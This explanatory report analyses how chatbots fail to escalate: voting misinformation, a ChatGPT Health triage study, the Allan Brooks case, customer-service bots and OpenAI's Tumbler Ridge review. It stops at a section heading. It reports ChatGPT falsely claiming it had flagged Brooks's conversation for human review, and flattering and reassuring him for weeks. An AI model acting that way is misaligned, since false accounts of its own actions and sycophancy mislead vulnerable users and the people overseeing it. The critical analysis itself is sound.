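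If all these percentages refer to the same full set of prompts, the share of responses that were neither false nor refusals also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots became both more helpful and more misleading. If nothing else changed, false answers replaced 17 of the 31 percentage points of refusals, so refusing had been the better response in more than half of those cases.

By October 2026, non-answers were more common on voting questions. Gardner reports that 14% of English responses to a set of voting questions were a refusal, an error or blank, compared with 32% for the same questions in Spanish. Companies can also restrict a topic, as Google announced in December 2023 that it would do for some election questions, so non-answers don't always reflect a model's uncertainty. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude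 were answering more questions about the midterms. A policy change can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

To measure whether a model abstains at the right times, a tester has to count its refusals and also find out which of the declined questions it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini by telling it to guess, and found that it would have got most of the declined questions wrong. Comparable figures for the newest chatbots with web search seem to be scarce, but the June voting test suggests that they are still too confident, because the models often gave a definite answer without warning the voter that the rule was conditional or had recently changed.

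## Medical emergencies that a health chatbot did not treat as urgent

A chatbot that confidently states an outdated ballot deadline can cause someone to miss the chance to vote. When it answers a health question, it also has to assess how soon the person needs care, which clinicians call triage. Advice to go to hospital, like a hotline banner, is a form of escalation that works only if the user acts on it.

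A chatbot under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triages when it recommends more. Under-triage is usually the worse error, so the threshold for sending people to hospital should be low. For example, if missing an emergency does 50 times as much harm as a needless trip, a chatbot should send everyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 2% (1 in 51).

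On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a dedicated part of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's health data (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) that it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. That figure, which led most of the news coverage, comes from only two illnesses.

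### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to appendicitis, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, and by adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care (such as a lack of transport) and an "anchoring" remark (such as a friend having said it was nothing serious). ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 messages once, in a new conversation.

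The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. To set the correct answers, three physicians on the research team independently rated every case using published guidelines. Their agreement was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They accepted a single level as correct for half of the cases and two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge" cases.

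### Two illnesses behind one figure

Among the clear cases, ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency for 93% of messages about conditions that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. It was right much less often for patients who could stay at home (35%) and for emergencies (48%). It overstated the urgency of 83 of the 128 home-care messages, but did not send any of those patients to an emergency department.

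Changing the threshold for urgency would not fix both errors. Making every recommendation one level more urgent would catch all the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health had recommended care within 24–48 hours for each of them, but it would also send to hospital nearly everyone who could safely wait a day or two.

The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) break the emergencies down by illness:

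| Emergency | Rated too low, with test results | Rated too low, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% comes from the first two rows (33 of 64). The researchers added the other four illnesses on 27 January, after a referee questioned the small number of emergencies. Across all six, the figure is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, since a different choice of illnesses could change either one a lot. The 16 variants don't make the estimates much more reliable. In the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), the same referee objects that the variations hardly affected the answers, and that the researchers had therefore not really tested the model 960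 times.

### Why the model's own advice is fragile

When the model's advice is the only means of escalation, a model that underestimates the danger will also fail to escalate. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that errors may occur because very mild and very severe cases are too rare in the training data. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because strokes are also severe and ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly every time. Stroke has well-known signs, and web pages that list them usually tell the reader to call an ambulance. An asthma attack can often be managed at home and becomes an emergency gradually, so the model has to predict whether it will get worse.

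The asthma patient in the test had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. This is a warning sign because fast breathing should lower carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health recognised the sign but still recommended seeking care within 24–48 hours, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the study's lead author, said it seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable", according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). That fits the explanations it gave, though a model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer.

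Reassuring details can also change the advice. ChatGPT Health under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, only when the message included test results. Some of the under-triaged answers cited the normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring. But across both illnesses, the effect of adding results was small enough to be due to chance. Four of the five under-triaged answers went to Black patients. The study found no significant effect of race overall, but it had too few of these cases to rule one out. The researchers sent each message only once, so they can't say how often the same message would get a different answer.

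In edge cases, anchoring remarks increased how often the recommendation changed, from 3.3% to 13.3%. However, 30 of the 32 answers that changed with a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases.

ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. An operator therefore couldn't have relied on low confidence to choose which answers to check again.

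### A crisis message that appeared inconsistently

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and ran each of the resulting 14 cases in 16 variants. The banner appeared on 41 of the 224 answers, all from just 4 of the cases.

For one patient, who mentioned a specific method, the banner appeared on all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms and on none when it added normal test results. For another, it appeared on all 16 answers with test results and on 7 of 16 without them, so test results don't consistently suppress it. The second patient's 16 messages without test results described the same suicidal thoughts and differed only in details such as the patient's sex or access to transport, so either the wording or chance must have decided whether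 the banner appeared.

Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Gizmodo that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for inconsistency is much stronger than the evidence for inversion:

| Patient's suicidal thoughts | Answers with a banner |
|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 16 of 96 |
| Active, without a method | 23 of 96 |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 2 of 32 |

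The researchers told the referees that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity. If the banner favoured low-risk patients, the passive group should have seen it most. All 23 banners in the middle row came from one scenario.

A reply could still be safe without a banner. In both versions, the patient who mentioned a method got advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. The researchers counted only banners, so some replies may have named a hotline in the text. Outside testers also can't tell whether a detector missed these messages or flagged them but triggered no action, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened with his messages.

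### Written cases and real conversations

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also said that it designed the product for follow-up questions. The study's prompt ruled these out by limiting ChatGPT Health to the information in the message and requiring it to pick an urgency level even if it would normally ask for more.

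Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clear and complete, so the chatbot is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real patients give. The well-organised information made the chatbot's task easier, but being unable to ask for more made it harder, and the study can't show which effect was larger.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They gave the 60 cases, without the variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not among them because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. They changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both:

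| Question and answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The form of the answer had little effect on the overall score but a large effect on scores for emergencies. Most of the extra "misses" in prose answers seem to come from how they were scored. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the two models that graded the prose often scored such answers as 24–48 hours.

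Having to answer with a letter doesn't excuse ChatGPT Health's choice of the option that lets a patient wait two days, but this requirement can itself cause errors. In a separate experiment with one asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency option in at most 24% of trials when they had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how that advice is scored.

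The right answer is also disputed. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers, and the physician who reviewed the replication didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for the asthma patient. One reviewer's judgment is weaker evidence than that of three physicians who worked from guidelines, but if the reviewer is right, the headline figure loses most of its support. A better test would let the chatbot ask questions and give it scripted answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment.

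### Where chatbots have done better

On the 60 cases without variations, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80% of the time, close to the other models' 81.8%. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% in a single run when Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician. All six models referred the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department every time with the original prompt, with or without test results.

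Other studies also report mixed results. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that ChatGPT's triage was acceptable in 72 of 90 answers and too low in nine. Only 12 of its 30 crisis responses were complete. Xi (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. That study looked at what patients did afterwards, which written cases can't show, but a dedicated symptom checker may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

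### What the lawsuits allege

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026, one of several people to sue the company over medical advice that year. He alleges that he asked ChatGPT for months about symptoms such as dizziness, and that it told him to rest in a recliner and seek help only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). He then had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, that nearly killed him. ChatGPT also allegedly told him to ignore friends who urged him to get care, according to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*.

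Other lawsuits concern medicines and drugs more than triage. David Rosenthal, a Washington man who was hospitalized with mental health problems, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT made a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, blames his overdose on ChatGPT's advice about combining substances.

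OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. In the Nelson case, it added that the conversations were with an earlier version that is no longer available (Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). Winters also used an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026.

In its objection to the Mount Sinai test, OpenAI argues that follow-up questions give the chatbot more context, but Winters alleges that months of conversation made him less likely to seek care. If he is right, a longer exchange can reinforce a wrong judgement as well as correct it. The suits can't show how often this happens, because people sue over conversations that ended badly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* describes a family who credit the chatbot with getting their father help in time and so had no reason to sue.

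OpenAI began offering Health to adults across the United States on 23 July, the day after Winters sued, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Neither the January test nor Winters's conversations involved this version.

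## Allan Brooks and customer-service bots: handoffs that never reached a person

In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health could only advise patients to seek help themselves. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who used ChatGPT in May 2025, asked it to report their conversation to OpenAI's staff. It told him several times that it had, but it had no way to do so. When he wrote to OpenAI's support desk himself, he got advice on personalisation settings. Bank and shop customers face a milder form of the same problem when they have to go through a bot to reach staff.

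### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Brooks was 47, ran a recruiting business in Ontario and had no history of mental illness. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed against OpenAI, the conversation began when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. It moved on to his idea that numbers can change over time. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", called it revolutionary and said it could crack the encryption that protects global payments. He was using GPT-4o, which was unusually prone to flattery that spring.

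Brooks spent more than 300 hours in these conversations over 21 days. His lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him each time. He wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, with ChatGPT's help. He began to doubt the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. His conversation with Gemini, unlike the one with ChatGPT, did not already contain weeks of agreement.

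Brooks's suit is now part of the coordinated California proceeding that includes the Raines' case. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2025) that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

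### "Marked for human review"

Brooks gave the full transcript, which is more than a million words long, to Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, mostly on safety. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened once Brooks realised the discovery was worthless and told ChatGPT to report the matter to OpenAI.

ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks doubted this, it told him that his words of distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT replied that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

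Adler knew from his years at OpenAI that ChatGPT had no such function, but the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added one since he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A user in distress had very little chance of spotting the falsehood if a former safety researcher needed to check with the company.

The claim about automatic flags differs slightly from the claim about manual ones because OpenAI did run automated moderation. A classifier may well have flagged Brooks's messages. But Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT cannot detect whether that has happened, so its statement was a guess even if it was true.

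The false reports also weaken one of the lawyers' own arguments. ChatGPT had listed the effects on Brooks, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, and in the complaint the lawyers treat this list as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition. The list shows that the information was in the conversation, but not that anyone at OpenAI had read it. The false reports are a good reason not to assume that anyone had.

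Nobody has published a diagnosis of why the model made up a report in this case. A plausible explanation is that its training text contains many customer-service exchanges in which an agent promises to escalate a complaint, and that a user who demands a report seems to want this reply. Cursor's support bot similarly invented a login policy when it lacked an answer.

ChatGPT misled other users besides Brooks about what it could do. Adler mentions a man killed by police in April 2025 who had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of its categories covers replies in which a chatbot claims access, actions or commitments that it cannot plausibly have. All 19 people received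 messages that misrepresented either the chatbot's abilities or its sentience. Conversations tended to continue for longer after a false claim about abilities, though the claims may not have been the cause. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, the study can't show how often ordinary users receive such claims.

### Running the classifiers afterwards

Adler also tested whether software could have noticed the problem. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a set of classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. They differ from the moderation classifiers in the Raine case because the ones Adler used score the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's risk. He ran several of them on parts of the transcript. In one conversation, with just over 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged most of what it wrote:

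| What the classifier looks for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

These rates are very high, but they come from one conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. It would help to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats. GPT-4o flattered many people who were not deluded, and if the classifiers also flagged 70% of its messages to them, they would be of little use for finding someone like Brooks. Agreement can also be harmless. A tutor who confirms a string of correct answers would presumably score highly on at least two of the four.

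Automatic labels can also be wrong. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages in their study. Two researchers confirmed the label for only 82 of the 133 user messages it marked as violent thoughts (62%), and for 69 of the 81 it marked as suicidal thoughts (85%). A label from such a tool is therefore a reason to read the conversation and check.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". There may have been no signal at all. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, notes that OpenAI had not committed to using the tools in practice, and that it was unclear whether the company was running any safety classifiers on Brooks's conversations at the time.

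### The support desk

Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team directly to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered the full transcripts. He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands and had urged him to contact government agencies.

After an automated screening message, Brooks received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was a report of psychological harm and asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about hallucination that suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

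It isn't clear who wrote these messages. Adler describes the advice on names and memory as a personal reply, while the complaint says it took several emails to get past automated responses and reach a person. The support agent who eventually answered wrote that the experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". The complaint doesn't say whether the agent passed the case to anyone who could act on it.

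Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports a similar allegation in a later lawsuit. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that it did not respond to four suicide notifications he sent in 2025. If that is right, better detection would not have helped, because Hebert had already notified the company himself.

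### What a working handoff needs

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to bring in a person. A reliable handoff has five parts:

1. **A trigger.** The user's request, a classifier's score or the model's own judgement starts the process.
2. **A function the model can call.** The operator gives the model a list of actions, such as opening a support case. The model requests one in a fixed format, and the software carries it out.
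3. **A confirmation.** The software returns a result, such as a case number or an error message, and the model tells the user what happened.
4. **A staffed queue.** Somebody with the authority to act reads the case soon enough for it to matter.
5. **Context.** That person receives the conversation or an accurate summary, so the user doesn't have to start again.

A classifier can also open a case without the model's involvement. The model still needs to receive the outcome, or its answer will be a guess when the user asks.

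Brooks supplied the trigger on both routes, and most of what should have followed was missing:

| Part | Through ChatGPT | Through the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | He asked for a report several times | He asked for the safety or legal team |
| Function | None | Not public |
| Confirmation | Invented | None that the complaint mentions |
| Staffed queue | None that ChatGPT could reach | An agent answered after several emails |
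| Context | The conversation held everything, but ChatGPT could not send it | He offered transcripts, and the first replies ignored his account |

Adding a reporting function would not have been enough, because somebody has to receive the reports. In the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Some warnings did reach Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in March 2025 received puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and forwarded them to colleagues to look into.

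The missing confirmation would be the easiest part to fix. A grounding check on a refund policy has to interpret a document, but the system can check a model's claim to have reported something against the log of functions the model has called. If the log contains no successful call to a reporting function, the claim is false and the system can hold the reply back. The software would still have to recognise such claims however they are worded. An operator can also state in the system prompt that the model cannot contact staff, and give it the address of a service that can.

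### Customers in loops

Banks had this problem before language models were common in customer service. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Customers complained of getting stuck in loops of unhelpful replies, unable to reach a member of staff. The bureau also warned that a bot might not recognise when a customer was disputing a charge, even though a dispute can create legal duties for the bank. The escalation trigger fails in such cases because the customer may never use the word that sets it off. The report drew on complaints, so it can't show what share of customers got stuck.

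In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

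The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Shared among 45 people, that is about 44 calls each per week, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. Unless the calls were very long, the bot had done the work of far fewer than 45 people. The bank may have had other reasons to expect less work, but a bot's ability to transfer calls is of limited use if too few people remain to answer them.

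Broader evidence is more limited. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries for its 2026 trends report. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The figure doesn't separate customers who never reached a person from those who got a useless answer, and it means about four in five got some benefit.

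### Paying a bot to keep callers away from staff

Support managers often track containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching staff. It is easy to measure and close to what the company saves. But a caller who gives up counts as contained, just like one whose problem the bot has solved. In this invented example, a company with 1,000 callers makes the option to transfer harder to find:

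| | Easy transfer | Hidden transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Staff solve the problem | 250 | 100 |
| Caller gives up | 150 | 300 |
| Containment | 75% | 90% |
| Problems solved | 85% | 70% |

Containment improves by 15 percentage points while the number of people with an unsolved problem doubles. A team that tries several versions of a bot and keeps the one with the highest containment will tend to end up with one that hides the transfer to a person, even if nobody intends it.

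Pricing can create the same incentive. Intercom launched its support bot, Fin, at $0.99 per resolution, and has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. On these terms, the vendor earns nothing when the bot hands a customer to a person, but can earn its fee when a customer gives up. The client has reason to object to paying for false resolutions, but will notice them only if it checks.

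The problem resembles the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A bot that earns a point for each conversation that ends without staff, and nothing for a transfer, scores best by never transferring anyone. A penalty for leaving a customer's problem unsolved would change that, but the company would then need to know which problems the bot had solved. It could ask customers, or count those who come back about the same problem within a week.

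### The case for automated support

Companies have good reasons to automate customer service. Bots can answer at any hour without putting people on hold, and the consumer finance bureau cited an estimate that they save about $0.70 per interaction. OpenAI also automates its own support, which Zeff quotes it as wanting to "reimagine" as "an AI operating model that continuously learns and improves".

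Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published some of the most favourable figures. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as those served by human agents, and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. The drop in repeat enquiries is the most persuasive result, because customers who had given up would probably have come back. However, Klarna reported these figures itself, and the bot may have received the easier questions. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

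The best independent evidence supports having AI assist human agents instead. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced, and customers asked for a manager less often. But a person was in every conversation from the start, so the study provides little evidence about bots that work alone.

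### Rights to reach a person

European law has gone furthest in guaranteeing access to a human, mostly for particular kinds of service. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules on financial contracts sold at a distance have given consumers the right to human intervention when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterwards. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human intervention in certain decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing a loan, but not in ordinary support queries.

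Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 is broader, covering large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and transport. It gave them a year to adapt. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and must answer 95% of requests to speak to a person within three minutes on average.

Americans have weaker protection. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing one button, but it had not issued the rule when its leadership changed in early 2025. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services but doesn't give those users a right to reach the company's staff.

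Even the Spanish rule mainly ensures that a handoff starts and that the wait is short. An agent who answered in two minutes would meet the time limit, but would not have helped Brooks if they had not seen his conversation and could only explain the settings menu.

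## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account that was flagged, reviewed and banned but not reported

Allan Brooks could not get OpenAI's staff to act on his conversation. In June 2025 they did read the ChatGPT messages of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, after software flagged her account for gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI failed after detection and human review, both in deciding whom to tell and in keeping a banned user out.

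### What OpenAI has confirmed

The most reliable account of OpenAI's role is a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In it, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

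Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that OpenAI had not contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her before then. That spring Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

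### What the plaintiffs allege

Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. They accept most of the sequence above but describe the June decision very differently. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

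Thirty of the suits, filed on 2 September, also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the allegation to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' account |
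|---|---|---|
| **What the review found** | No credible and imminent planning that met the threshold | A "credible threat of gun violence against real people" |
| **What reviewers recommended** | Not covered in the letter to Solomon | Telling the RCMP |
| **Who decided** | Lehane had no part in it, and the investigators report to Kwon | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| **Why** | The case fell short of the threshold; public relations played no role | Fear of political and public relations damage |

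Kwon's denial is about who made the decision and why, and doesn't contradict the claim that some employees wanted to call the police, which the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported in February. The claim about Lehane is less well supported. The plaintiffs make it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but do not know first-hand. Internal messages from June 2025 could settle it if the cases reach discovery.

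Careful reviewers can read the same threat differently, so the decision not to report her could have been reasonable even if two of them did want to report her. A company needs a rule for such disagreements. It could refer a case to the police whenever any trained reviewer asks, which would catch more real threats but also send the police to more harmless people. Or it could let a manager decide, which is defensible only if the manager has read the evidence and has no stake in keeping the matter quiet. OpenAI has not said publicly which rule it used.

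### A threshold with two conditions

In ordinary usage, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence is close. A rule that requires both keeps the police away from people who are venting or writing fiction. It also leaves out a person who seriously intends violence but does not plan to act soon.

That may be what happened here. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date might have hesitated to call it imminent. The word suits an emergency that needs an immediate response. It doesn't fit well when a person is dangerous over many months, even though the police, doctors and a school would then have far more time to help.

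Van Rootselaar's chat logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, became public on 8 December 2026. *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in December 2024 she told ChatGPT she wanted to "go on like, a historical shooting". The remark clearly expresses intent but gives no victim, place or date. She made it about six months before the ban, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's software missed it or flagged it without any result.

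Someone might tell a chatbot about a wish to kill but leave out the target, means and timing for several reasons. A user who wants sympathy or a violent story can get a reply without giving these details. The user may not have a plan yet. Or the details may be somewhere the company can't see, such as in a conversation with another chatbot or in the user's home. Giansante notes that the authorities are examining Van Rootselaar's mental health care and her access to weapons in the house.

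OpenAI made a similar point when it asked the court to send the cases to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). This is a fair argument about where to hold a trial, but it is also a reason to refer a doubtful case to local police. A message that looks inconclusive to a reviewer in California could mean much more to a local officer who can check whether there are guns in the house.

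An invented example shows how much a demand for details can cost. Suppose that each of the three details appears in the chats of 40% of people who go on to attack someone, and that the details appear independently of one another:

| A report requires | Share of future attackers reported |
|---|---|
| Target, means and timing | 6% |
| Any two of them | 35% |
| Any one of them | 78% |

In practice, these details probably appear together more often than this, because someone with a date in mind usually has a place in mind too. The strictest rule would then catch more than 6% and the loosest fewer than 78%, but the rules would rank in the same order. The loosest rule would also lead to the most reports of innocent people, since thriller writers mention weapons and angry employees name their bosses.

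### What changed in the criteria

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had refined its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Mental health and behavioural experts now help the company with difficult cases. OpenAI has also relaxed the criteria so that a user need not have stated the target, means and timing, a change its April post also describes. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had previously required all three details or had only given them a lot of weight.

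The wording of the standard may also have changed. O'Leary described the June test as a search for imminent *planning* and the newer one as a judgement about imminent *risk*. A reviewer has to find planning in the text, but can estimate risk from a user's whole history. However, Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, gives the standard that OpenAI applied in June as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", so the two may differ only in phrasing.

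O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. This is a significant admission about the old threshold, but it is weak evidence that the new one works, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended. A better test would have reviewers judge a mix of old cases without knowing which few had led to violence. The company could then count how many dangerous users and how many harmless ones they referred.

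OpenAI's looser criteria were probably in force before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts took place "several months" before the letter, and the shooting was only 16 days before it. OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence under the old rule to see which it would now report, but O'Leary's letter mentions no such review. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about when the criteria had changed.

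No one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes they "could have been prevented". A report would have given the police a name and some alarming messages, but their options would have depended on Canadian law, what else they knew about her, and whether she was willing to accept help.

### What a ban leaves in place

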